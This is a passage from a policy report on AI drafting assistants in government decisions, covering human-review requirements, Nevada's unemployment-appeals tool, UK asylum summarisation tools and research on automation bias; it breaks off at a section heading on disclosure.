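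Retrieval does much less to prevent the misuse of real sources, and may even increase it. If a tool with a good search engine had drafted the HHS notices, it might well have found the three real articles and named the right journals. Those citations would then have passed any automatic lookup, and only someone who read the study of adults with multiple partners would have found that it shows nothing about how adolescents make decisions.

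Better models can do some of that reading. A current model that compares the study with the claim would probably flag that the subjects were adults. This works best as a separate check, where the model is given only the sentence and the passage it cites, not the outcome the official wants. When an official asks a model to "find support for" a claim, it will tend to return the closest thing available. Asking what the evidence shows makes it easier for the model to answer that it shows nothing.

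But some misreadings are harder to eliminate because they are matters of degree. Lawyers can disagree about whether a ruling on one tax provision extends to another, and a small study may support a cautious claim but not a confident one. Slight overstatement is also very common in ordinary writing. The full headline of Vohnoutka's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026), a HealthDay news story, adds that the judge "Finds HHS Used Fake Sources". Crosscheck also wrote that the judge "found" that HHS had built its policy on citations that do not exist. Cooper had written only that the studies appeared not to exist or not to support the claims. An assistant that relied on either page would repeat the overstatement, even though its link would be genuine.

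Better models could help most with ignored evidence. A busy officer may never open a 100-page reply that arrives three days late, but a model can read it in seconds and report that it contradicts the draft, provided the model receives the reply. If an officer had copied the *KMG Wires* file into a drafting tool on 6 March, the tool could have correctly reported that the supplier had not answered, but two days later this would have been wrong. The assistant should put the date of the file it read at the top of the draft, so that the official knows to check for anything that has arrived since.

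## What counts as real human review

Source links and visible gaps make a draft easier to check, but they help the affected person only if an official checks it. Agencies that use AI for binding decisions nearly always promise that a person will review the output, but that review can range from spending an afternoon with the file to clicking "approve".

### The five parts of a review

An official who spends ten minutes scrolling through a draft and corrects the punctuation is still rubber-stamping it if they never compare its findings with the file.

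For a review to be meaningful, the reviewer needs:

- authority to change the outcome;
- information, meaning the record itself as well as the model's account of it;
- time to read the parts of the record that matter;
- competence to recognise a mistake of fact or law in this kind of case; and
- willingness to disagree with the draft.

A review can fail for lack of any one of these. In the Colorado pay-cut case, a new caseworker with the whole file and a free afternoon might not know that the state's guidance asks about other workers in the same class. A veteran would know this, but with only four minutes she may not notice that nobody asked the worker whether they objected. An official with full legal authority may still avoid changing drafts after learning that every change leads to an awkward conversation with a supervisor.

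Authority is the easiest of the five to provide, because an agency can grant it with one sentence in a policy. Giving reviewers time costs money, and willingness is hard even to measure. When an agency promises human oversight, it is worth checking which of the five it offers.

### What the law requires of the reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an agency cannot avoid the article by having someone click through each case. Oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an official routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

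The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts a similar test into legislation. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about which cases qualify. The Act also relaxes the previous rules, so agencies may now automate most significant decisions if they inform people and let them respond, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as religion, health or political opinions. Asylum claims usually involve at least one of these.

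Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can interpret, disregard or reverse its output and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division of duties does not match the causes of automation bias, which include motivation and the organisation of work as well as design. A software company can put a warning on the screen, but the agency decides how many files each caseworker must close. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because for many decisions nobody can establish what an unbiased reviewer would have decided.

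These duties do not yet apply to benefits and asylum tools. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them until 2 December 2027 for these tools.

In the United States, OMB's April 2025 rules require federal agencies to train the people who operate high-impact AI, provide suitable human oversight, and give affected people a way to appeal. But an agency can avoid the high-impact label, and with it the duty to ensure real oversight, by asserting that an official already oversees the decision and is its "principal basis." The rules also bind only federal agencies, not state unemployment offices.

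The European rules are the most specific about reviewers' authority and competence. None of the four expressly requires that reviewers have enough time, though the AI Act's duty to support them could reasonably cover it. A trained official with full authority but only three minutes per file could satisfy much of the wording and still miss most of the mistakes.

### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada's tool for unemployment appeals writes the whole draft ruling, so much depends on the official who reviews it. The state's employment department, DETR, developed the tool with Google. After a referee hears the claimant and the employer over Zoom, the tool compares the transcript and documents with Nevada law and earlier appeals, then writes a ruling that approves, denies or modifies the claim. The referee can sign the ruling or revise it.

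DETR's estimate of how long the referee's review takes has risen. In 2024, its IT administrator, Carl Stanfield, said that the existing process took three hours on average and that the tool could produce a ruling within five minutes (The Nevada Independent, *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*). In 2025, he told Route Fifty that the referee might then spend three to five minutes checking the ruling. By March 2026, a spokesperson estimated that the review would take 10 to 30 minutes (The Nevada Independent, *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*).

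The longer estimate is more reassuring but still short for a difficult case. Stanfield said a hearing can last up to five hours. At 150 spoken words a minute, a five-hour hearing would produce a transcript of about 45,000 words, which would take three hours to read at an ordinary pace. A referee with 30 minutes has to rely on spot checks and memory.

A referee's memory of the hearing is a real safeguard, because a referee who heard the witnesses can notice if the draft misreports them. "They were there," Stanfield said of the referees. Their review comes much closer to the rule in *Morgan*, that the one who decides must hear, than a review by someone who has only seen the papers. Memory works less well as a safeguard if the referee has held dozens of other hearings since.

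Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, said in Gizmodo's article *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* that the tool would save time only if the review was very cursory. But in long cases, it can save time even with a longer review. If a ruling would have taken three hours, a five-minute draft and a 30-minute review save almost two and a half. Stanfield also said that a referee can write a very simple ruling in about 15 minutes, so the tool may save nothing there. Most of the savings therefore have to come from cases with several witnesses and many exhibits, which also need the longest checks.

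DETR tested the tool on old appeals. The tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, said the agency had fixed both problems, though teaching the tool to rule accurately was "taking a lot longer than we thought". A referee would have found the missing information harder to spot than the wrong citations.

The contract requires the tool to make decisions that state workers judge correct 90% of the time, and the state wants a somewhat higher rate. At 90%, one ruling in ten would be wrong before review. The project costs $2.6 million, of which the state had spent about $1.1 million by March 2026.

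State Senator Skip Daly questioned whether the tool would save much time if people still had to check its work, and warned, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Senator Dina Neal objected that the tool can be used without claimants' consent. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, considered Google's platform secure but worried that reviewers would trust the rulings too much.

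DETR's main answer is that people stay in charge. Sewell said everything must have human review, and two state workers take part in the process. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a technology award, states that referees keep "complete decision-making authority". This is a good answer to the fear that a machine will issue rulings by itself, but not to Daly's point about habit, because a referee can keep full authority and gradually stop using it.

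Referees may use that authority less often if disagreeing with a draft draws scrutiny. Sewell told Gizmodo that when a referee revises a draft, DETR will investigate the discrepancy. An investigation can find faults in the tool, but it also draws attention only to referees who disagree. In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll argues that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts becomes "the bottleneck". DETR could reduce the pressure to agree by also investigating a random sample of the drafts that referees sign unchanged.

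Factual mistakes are especially important to catch at this stage. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, pointed out that a district court cannot replace the referee's view of the facts with its own. If a referee adopts an invented fact, the claimant may be unable to get a judge to correct it.

Speed was less urgent by the time the tool was ready. According to Sewell, the pandemic backlog of appeals had fallen to fewer than 5,000 by 2024. DETR claimed in a 2025 award entry that the tool had cut turnaround times by "up to 75%" and got benefits to people sooner, but in March 2026 the agency was still planning to start using it in the coming weeks, so the 75% probably comes from tests. The tool could still be valuable in another crisis like the pandemic, when weekly claims in Nevada rose from about 20,000 to 200,000.

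Lyle (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* that DETR had begun using the tool for appeals by September 2026. Neal said nobody had yet reviewed cases where the system failed or where automation bias may have affected the result. She is proposing an oversight bill for the legislative session that begins in February 2027. Senator Edgar Flores said lawmakers had heard of people who could not reach a human during their appeals, though he did not link these cases to the Google tool. The legislature could start by asking how often referees change a draft's outcome and how long they spend on the drafts they leave unchanged.

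### The UK's asylum tools

The UK Home Office uses AI before anyone drafts a decision. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can be 50 pages or longer. Its Asylum Policy Search tool answers caseworkers' questions by finding and summarising official notes on conditions in the applicant's country.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives the official results of small pilots between May and December 2024. Caseworkers with the summary tool took 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts than a comparison group. The search tool saved 37 minutes per case. When assessors checked samples of decisions, a similar share passed with and without the tools.

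In the pilot, technical specialists checked every summary before caseworkers could use it and removed the 9% they found to be inaccurate or missing information. The finding that the summary tool did not affect decision quality is therefore fairly good news about sound summaries, but it shows almost nothing about whether caseworkers would catch faulty ones.

Few summaries now get such a check. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, reports that Home Office specialists checked just 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. Open Rights Group campaigns to ban AI from immigration decisions and wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, but its figures come from ministers' answers and letters and from freedom of information responses. It overstates its case in claiming that the summaries have "no quality assurance", since checking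 0.3% of them is limited quality assurance. Checking so few can give a rough idea of how often the tool fails, but it leaves almost all of the faulty summaries in use.

The group also reports that the error rate in these checks was higher than in the pilot. Sam Illingworth (2026) writes in a newsletter article, *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, that 45 of 203 checked summaries failed, or 22%. That would be alarming if the specialists chose the summaries at random and applied the pilot's standard. But the Home Office has not published its marking form, so outsiders cannot tell whether a "failure" means an invented event or a misspelt village name. Open Rights Group says the tool runs on GPT-4o. That model dates from 2024, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes.

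In March 2026 Open Rights Group published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion it had commissioned from barristers. The barristers accepted that the Home Office can lawfully use AI in asylum cases if there are proper safeguards and a person really makes the decision. They worried about officials relying on a summary instead of the transcript. If the summary left out something important, the official would have failed to consider relevant evidence, which can make a decision unlawful.

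Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful* reports the Home Office's reply that "AI will not decide asylum claims". In October, a spokesperson similarly said that trained caseworkers make the decisions and cannot use the tools in isolation. But the barristers had asked whether caseworkers still read the evidence, and had not claimed that the software issues refusals. The Home Office gave a better answer in a freedom of information response, quoted in the opinion, which states that the decision-maker must still review the full transcript.

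The barristers doubted that caseworkers read everything to confirm each summary, because they found it hard to see how the tool could then save any time. Judging by the pilot figures, reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. The barristers' argument goes too far, because a caseworker who already knows the outline of a story can read it faster, so the saving does not show whether caseworkers read every page. The barristers recommended technical measures that make caseworkers view the source material, and an audit trail recording each step, which would settle the question better than an assurance from either side.

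Official accounts of the rollout have been slightly confusing. Open Rights Group says the summary tool was released to all asylum caseworkers from April 2026, but on 28 April a minister told Parliament that it was "not yet fully operational", in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). The group treats both tools as now in use for every asylum decision. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the borders inspector has asked the group for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections, but has not confirmed an inspection.

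### How a summary can settle a case before review begins

Suppose an asylum seeker describes an arrest from six years ago at length, then mentions a more recent one in a single sentence on page 31 of the interview transcript. The AI assistant's summary covers only the first arrest, so the caseworker concludes that the police have probably lost interest in the applicant. Because every sentence in the summary is accurate, checking each one against the transcript would not reveal the missing arrest unless the reviewer also read page 31.

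An official may write the decision alone, with full authority and plenty of time, and still refuse the claim because of how an AI model prepared the information they relied on. The minister in *Peko-Wallsend* was in much the same position when he relied on an incomplete briefing.

The legal opinion cites research showing that language models summarising a long text can neglect material in the middle and miss what a speaker implies. An applicant who says "after that night I stopped going to church" may be describing a threat, but a summary might record only that the applicant no longer attends church. Most of this research dates from 2024, and better models should reduce such errors, but any two-page summary of 50 pages will still involve choices about what to include and leave out most of the material.

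Country information raises the same problem. If a policy note concludes that the police generally protect a minority but describes one province where they do not, a summary that omits the province could decide the claim of someone who lives there. The Home Office designed the search tool so that caseworkers need to open the full note. This is a sensible precaution, but a caseworker can open the note without reading it.

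The barristers suggested a tool that indexes the transcript instead of rewriting it, for example by listing the paragraphs in which the applicant describes torture. The official would then read the applicant's own words. An index can also omit something, but it is less likely to make the official think they already know the case.

If caseworkers want a summary as well, each sentence of it should link to the transcript. The Home Office's designers left references out of the pilot to keep the tool simple. Some caseworkers told the evaluators that this was why they saved little time, presumably because they had to search for each passage. Links would have made the tool faster to use and its summaries easier to check.

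### What careful review costs

Longer reviews reduce the number of drafts an official can check. An official who spends seven and a half hours only on reviews can check 45 drafts at 10 minutes each, or 15 at 30 minutes each. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of Nevada's tool or the Home Office's.

Now suppose that an agency produces 1,000 drafts, 9% of them are faulty, and reviewers catch 60% of the faulty ones. There are 90 faulty drafts, of which the reviewers catch 54. The other 36 go out as decisions. The result depends on both the error rate and the reviewers:

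| Faulty drafts per 1,000 | Decisions issued with a fault if reviewers catch 60% | If reviewers catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90 (the share removed from the Home Office pilot) | 36 | 9 |
| 100 (the most that Nevada's contract allows) | 40 | 10 |
| 220 (the rate Illingworth reports) | 88 | 22 |

These catch rates are assumptions, and experiments on automation bias suggest that real rates vary widely. A fault also does not always change the outcome. For example, a letter denying a claim can give the wrong hearing date even though the denial is correct.

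Suppose also that a 10-minute review catches 60% of the faulty drafts and a 30-minute review catches 90%. With 90 faulty drafts, the longer reviews would prevent 27 more faulty decisions but take 333 more hours, or about 12 hours for each faulty decision prevented. That seems clearly worth it for an asylum claim. A wrongful refusal can send someone back to persecution, and the legal opinion cites a report in *The Times* that each asylum appeal costs around £4,000. The extra time would be hard to justify for a permit to put tables on a pavement.

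Those extra hours also delay other people's decisions, which is the best argument for short reviews, but agencies often have more time for review than this suggests. If Nevada's referees really did take three hours per ruling, they could spend a full hour reviewing each of the tool's drafts and still save about two thirds of that time. An agency that adopts a drafting assistant should decide in advance how much of the saved time to use for checking, because otherwise all of it will probably go to clearing the backlog.

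Officials who write every word themselves also make mistakes, and tired ones make more, so the 36 faulty decisions should not be compared with zero. Amy Perez, who worked on modernising unemployment systems in Colorado and at the US Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that agencies should deploy these tools only after establishing that the tools are at least as good as a human. For a drafting assistant, the fair comparison is between officials working with it and the same officials working without it. The Home Office pilot attempted this comparison, but removing the faulty summaries first made it much less informative.

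### When there is nobody to review

Some officials doubt that agencies can keep paying for human review. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of staff and contract cuts: "we just don't have the resources anymore." He wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back to people (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

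Rojas was talking about AI agents and IT security, not about denying benefits. He also wanted the agents to have minimal privileges and the tools and networks to be monitored continuously. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop. So the remark is not evidence that the department has stopped reviewing decisions about people. But Rojas openly acknowledged that a promise of human review means little without the staff to carry it out, a problem that benefits and immigration offices share.

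Monitoring is a weaker substitute for review in binding decisions than in network security. A security team can often isolate a faulty program and restore the system. If an agency learns from monitoring in June that a tool wrongly denied benefits in March, it can pay what it owes, but some claimants may already have lost their homes.

An agency that cannot review every draft properly can limit the tool to fewer kinds of cases, or let software approve clear claims while officials handle possible refusals, much as Canada's immigration department does. Where legislation allows full automation, the agency can also acknowledge that it is automating the decision and provide the safeguards the law requires, including a person who will reconsider the case on request. It should not put an official's name on decisions that no official has had time to examine, because the letter would suggest that people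 had already had the human review they were entitled to, and they would be less likely to ask for it.

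## How people check machine drafts, and what makes them check better

An official with enough time, the whole file and full authority can still sign a wrong draft. Researchers have studied such mistakes mostly by having volunteers answer questions or check figures. Only a few experiments have involved officials or judges, and none of those measured how many faulty draft decisions they caught. The research is therefore better evidence of what helps or harms checking than of how often officials miss errors.

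### Automation bias and selective adherence

An official with automation bias trusts the machine too much. Selective adherence is a different problem, in which an official follows the machine's advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, and so uses the machine to support a prejudice.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested in the Netherlands whether people defer to algorithms more than to human experts, and whether stereotypes affect which predictions they accept. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, made by either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. But they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction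 came from the algorithm or the expert. Laux and Ruschemeier cite this work as a demonstration of automation bias in public administration, which is close to the opposite of what it found.

Those participants were members of the public. The version of the study published in a journal in 2023 added an experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, who showed neither bias. The researchers suspected that a recent scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits had made officials more alert to discrimination.

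In a 2022 review of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green argued that people mostly can't do the checking these policies demand, so the policies can make a faulty tool look safe. Later experiments partly support this. People do miss bad advice, but they also reject a lot of good advice, so they don't simply trust machines.

In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), for example, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a system that recommends where to police. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional intuition. This helps when the system is wrong and the officer is right, but it also means that good advice will do little to correct a biased officer. An official who already suspects that the worker in the Colorado pay-cut case is exaggerating will probably check a draft denial less carefully than a draft approval.

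### Caseworkers with an unreliable chatbot

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing benefits work. They recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits, who help people apply for benefits but don't decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food stamp rules. The researchers based the questions on mistakes that state agencies make. A control group of 31 worked alone. The other 94 saw a suggested answer to each question from a simulated chatbot, which was right between 53% and 100% of the time.

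The suggestions helped a great deal. Caseworkers answered 49% of questions correctly on their own and 70% on average with a chatbot, or 76% with the most accurate ones. But a wrong suggestion did serious damage, as the results for the 35 questions that sometimes came with one show:

| Question difficulty | Correct answers with no suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
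| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

The 30% is a rough figure because only four of these questions were easy, but it suggests that people will give up an answer they would have got right by themselves. People's estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were also almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They reported following about 70% of its suggestions.

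They also lost accuracy by ignoring good advice. With a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly, although copying it would have given them 100%. A family that needs food is better off with a correct answer than a wrong one, even if the caseworker thought carefully only about the wrong one. But the real chatbot that inspired the study scored 85% on the multiple-choice questions and 76% on a sample that it had to answer in its own words, so caseworkers who always copied it would pass on a wrong answer between one time in seven and one time in four.

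### Which errors people catch

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accurately describes an experiment in which people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort, but the experiment's full results are less discouraging.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025, *Bias in the Loop*) paid 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted the figures, some of them wrong. Half the participants only had to mark each figure as right or wrong. The other half also had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. This second group caught fewer errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Its overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the first group, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors.

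The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules about which emissions count. This pattern is worrying because a claim often depends on applying a rule, although officials know their rules better than online workers who have just read a tutorial. In the pay-cut case, a reviewer would probably notice if the draft gave the new wage as $52 instead of $25, but it would be much harder to notice that the draft never considered whether other workers in the same class had taken the same cut.

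People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no real difference. The bonus may have been too small, or perhaps money can't help people notice errors they don't understand.

### Experts on familiar tasks

Experts sometimes do better than these results suggest, but the evidence is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found that many studies reported automation bias while others found little or none. Findings also differed among studies of experts working in their own field.

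In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's advice. The important threshold was 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold only 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a right answer in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. The rate would be higher if it excluded cases where the AI was right and could not have misled them. Time pressure did not make the experts follow bad advice more often, but when they did follow it under time pressure, their errors were larger.

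*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. Again, people answered first and then saw advice. Both groups accepted wrong advice less than 10% of the time, and both were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The experiment tested only whether people follow false advice from a machine, so it could not show whether they would notice something the machine had left out, which is the main danger with a summary.

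Feeling familiar with a subject does not protect people from a machine's errors. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people used a chatbot to search for information. When its answer was wrong, those who rated themselves as more familiar with the topic were less likely to reach the right answer, as were those who trusted chatbots more. Years of experience also made little difference to the Los Angeles caseworkers' scores.

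A drafted decision is also harder to check than a percentage, because competent prose makes its errors less obvious. The Polish appeal judges who marked models' exam answers for *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* found "cardinal errors" in the written judgments, and one remarked that the work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully." Newer models make fewer such errors, which makes the remaining ones easier to miss.

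### What happened when officials and judges got the tools

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, ran a randomised trial with eight unemployment adjudicators in Colorado. Their tool suggested topics to follow up and then drafted questions for the worker or the employer, which the adjudicator could edit. It did not write decisions. The adjudicators worked on real past claims, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. Six of the department's quality reviewers then compared the questionnaires without knowing who or what had written them.

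All eight adjudicators called the tool useful. But it saved them an average of only four seconds per claim, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the reviewers saw no overall improvement in quality. In complicated cases, adjudicators spent as much time editing the draft as they saved by not writing it.

An agency that compares a model's drafts only with past practice can overestimate how much the model helps. In 54% of comparisons, reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions to the ones Colorado had originally sent, and in 31% they preferred the originals. But reviewers also preferred the questions adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. These adjudicators may have been better than average, or they may have taken more care because they had no backlog and knew that researchers were watching.

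The tool did seem to help two adjudicators who said it often pointed them to topics they would have missed. Their questionnaires were worse than their colleagues' when they worked without the tool, but not when they used it. Two people are a small sample, but it makes sense that new staff would gain the most.

A much larger trial in Pakistan found bigger benefits. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The largest group received JudgeGPT, an assistant that searches Pakistani law and links to its sources, and training in how to use it. One smaller group received JudgeGPT with only a general course on technology and law, and the other received only the course. In districts with a typical share of judges who had both the tool and the training, courts resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%, and appeals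 fell slightly.

This is the best evidence that drafting assistants can reduce delay without an obvious loss of quality. It does not show how well judges checked JudgeGPT's output, because litigants may not appeal against a mistake they can't see. The training increased judges' use of the tool to about four times that of judges who took the general course. It also shifted their use toward improving their own text and away from open-ended legal questions, where a wrong answer takes longer to detect.

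*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the combination performed worse than the better of the two alone. Working together reduced performance on making decisions but improved it on creating content. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either. A denial letter involves both a decision and some writing, so it makes sense to give the assistant more of the writing.

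### How a draft changes its reader's mind

A ready-made draft can change what an official thinks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which a chatbot's suggestions shifted both the opinions people expressed when writing with its help and the opinions they held.

A draft may sway an official less than it sways someone writing an opinion piece, because the official can compare it with the file. But if it sways officials at all, asking whether they agree with it is a poor check, because reading it may have led them to sincerely agree. They could even pass the test for an accountable reason.

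Numbers can have a similar effect. Thomson Reuters' *invisible judgments* recounts a study of 167 US federal magistrate judges, which found that they could make errors because of anchoring, the pull of a number already seen. Later research found that even irrelevant numbers skewed damages and sentences. If a draft proposes a penalty of $12,000, an official who thinks this is too high may settle on $9,000 without asking whether $2,000 would be right. Some evidence suggests that judges can correct for such biases when they know about them and want to.

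Officials can avoid the problem by deciding before they ask for a draft. Judge Rodriguez, of the federal district court for western Texas, told Minnesota Lawyer (2026) that in an area of law he knows particularly well, he sometimes decides first and then has AI write his ruling. He also co-wrote a survey of 112 federal judges, more than 60% of whom had used a popular AI tool at least once in their judicial work.

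### Asking for the official's view first

A drafting assistant can follow the same order by asking for the official's provisional view before showing its own. The evidence that this helps is encouraging but indirect. The tumour experts and the West Point sample rarely accepted wrong advice after giving their own answer, but neither result shows whether they would have accepted it more often if they had seen the advice first. Recchia and colleagues list delaying the AI's answer among the remedies other researchers have proposed.

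People risk becoming attached to what they wrote. In both samples in *What is Human in Judgment?*, people were more prone to stubbornness than to gullibility. The assistant can reduce this risk by responding with a fact instead of a competing verdict. For example, it can say "Your note doesn't mention the worker's email about the pay cut", which the official can look up, rather than "I would approve this claim", which invites an argument.

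The software should also hide the official's provisional view from the model until the model finishes its own analysis, so that the model does not just repeat that view.

If this takes an official 30 seconds per claim, 40 claims take 20 minutes. An agency could reduce the total time by requiring it only when the assistant finds a disputed fact or the decision would go against the affected person.

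### Leaving out the recommendation

The assistant could also decline to recommend an outcome. Doing this every time would lose the benefit of correct suggestions, which roughly tripled the Los Angeles caseworkers' accuracy on hard questions. Withholding only the doubtful recommendations, which researchers call selective prediction, is more promising. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this approach with clinicians and found that it reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, where a clinician misses a condition that the patient has.

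Perhaps people take a machine's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. In benefits work, an official who sees no recommendation might likewise assume that the claim is weak. The assistant should therefore explain why it made no recommendation, such as "I have not suggested an outcome because the file does not show whether the worker objected." The official then also knows what to do next.

An assistant can also give the case for both outcomes. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 192 online volunteers, who answered difficult questions with the help of a model that was right 75% of the time. Volunteers who first read arguments for both answers did better when the model was wrong but worse when it was right, and they did no better overall. Presenting both cases is worth the extra reading mainly where a wrong decision would be hard to undo.

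### Why general warnings fail

An official who sees the warning "AI can make mistakes. Please check this draft." on 40 drafts a week will soon stop reading it. Most of the drafts are fine, so skipping the warning usually does no harm, and people learn to skip it.

Gosciak and colleagues note that earlier research found only limited evidence that warnings work, and that warnings can also reduce trust in accurate suggestions. That loss of trust would make things worse for people who already ignore too much good advice. The AI Act's duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias has a similar weakness, because reviewers who know about the bias still have no more time and still don't know which paragraph is wrong.

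Explanations are not a dependable substitute. *‘Just like I thought’* found that adding them had no effect on how much the Dutch police officers trusted the recommendations. Ziadeh and Knoche found contradictory results for other types of explanation. In some studies, showing people evidence against a recommendation made them consider it for longer, but in another it seemed only to increase their workload.

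A specific question seems a better use of the official's attention than a general warning. In the pay-cut case, the assistant could ask, "Where does the file show that the worker accepted the new terms?" The official can't answer this properly without opening the file, but could tick a box marked "I have reviewed this draft" without doing so. No experiment described here compared the two approaches, so this is partly a guess. Limiting the assistant to one question makes it less annoying, but if that question is badly chosen, the assistant can't ask a better one.

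The assistant should put that question, and any other doubtful point, at the top of the draft, because people pay less attention as they go. The online workers who checked emissions figures spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest. If officials do the same, a doubtful finding on page four of a permit will get less scrutiny than the applicant's address on page one.

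Highlighting doubtful points may also lead officials to assume that everything else is safe. If the assistant flags only difficult points, it will miss the sort of error that hurt the caseworkers most, a wrong answer to an easy question. Agencies should therefore ask officials to check one or two unflagged findings in each contested case, and vary which ones.

### Making it cheap to check and to disagree

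Checking has to be easy, or busy people won't do it. Gosciak and colleagues suggest quoting the exact words of the policy beside each answer, so that a caseworker can verify it on the spot. They are still testing whether this improves accuracy. Earlier work found that people say they trust an answer more when it has citations, which could do harm if nobody reads the citations.

Having people do their own research is slower and can backfire. In another of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, volunteers searched the internet to check a model's long answers and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. A person who searches for support for a claim will usually find some. An assistant can reduce this risk for officials by quoting the passage that should settle the point, as long as it picks the right one.

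Disagreeing with a draft should take no more work than accepting it. Many review screens would let an official approve a draft with one click but require a written justification for changing it. The emissions experiment suggests that this arrangement reduces corrections, including unnecessary ones. It would be better to ask for a one-sentence reason either way, because a claimant deserves reasons whether the decision was written by the official or the machine. The official could write "Denied because the worker carried on for six weeks without objecting" or "Changed because the email of 3 May is an objection."

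Training is the most expensive of these measures and one of the few that researchers have tested on a large scale with people who decide real cases. The Pakistani judges' course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures, with assignments in between. Giving 1,000 officials the same nine hours of lectures would take 9,000 hours of staff time, or about a year's work for five full-time employees. The Pakistani results suggest that judges who get the tool with only general instruction hardly use it, so a busy agency that sends out a short video instead may see little benefit.

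### Testing whether officials catch errors

Agencies can't count on the public to demand careful checking. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to judge the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. People considered decisions by an algorithm less fair than those by a human. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if the human barely looked at it. Among Black liberals, the gap only narrowed. An agency that wants to appear fair therefore has little reason to require more than a token review.

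An agency could test whether its reviews work by having staff put a few drafts with known faults into the normal queue each month and count how many the officials catch. Staff would withdraw the rest before anyone sends them. The faults should include misapplied rules and missing evidence as well as wrong dates, which people are fairly good at spotting. Officials may resent these tests, especially if managers use the results to rank them.

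## Whether to disclose the model's part, and to whom

An agency can mention human review in its letters even if the review was careless. In early 2026, Canada's immigration department mentioned human review in a refusal letter that contained a glaring factual mistake.

### A refusal with a disclaimer

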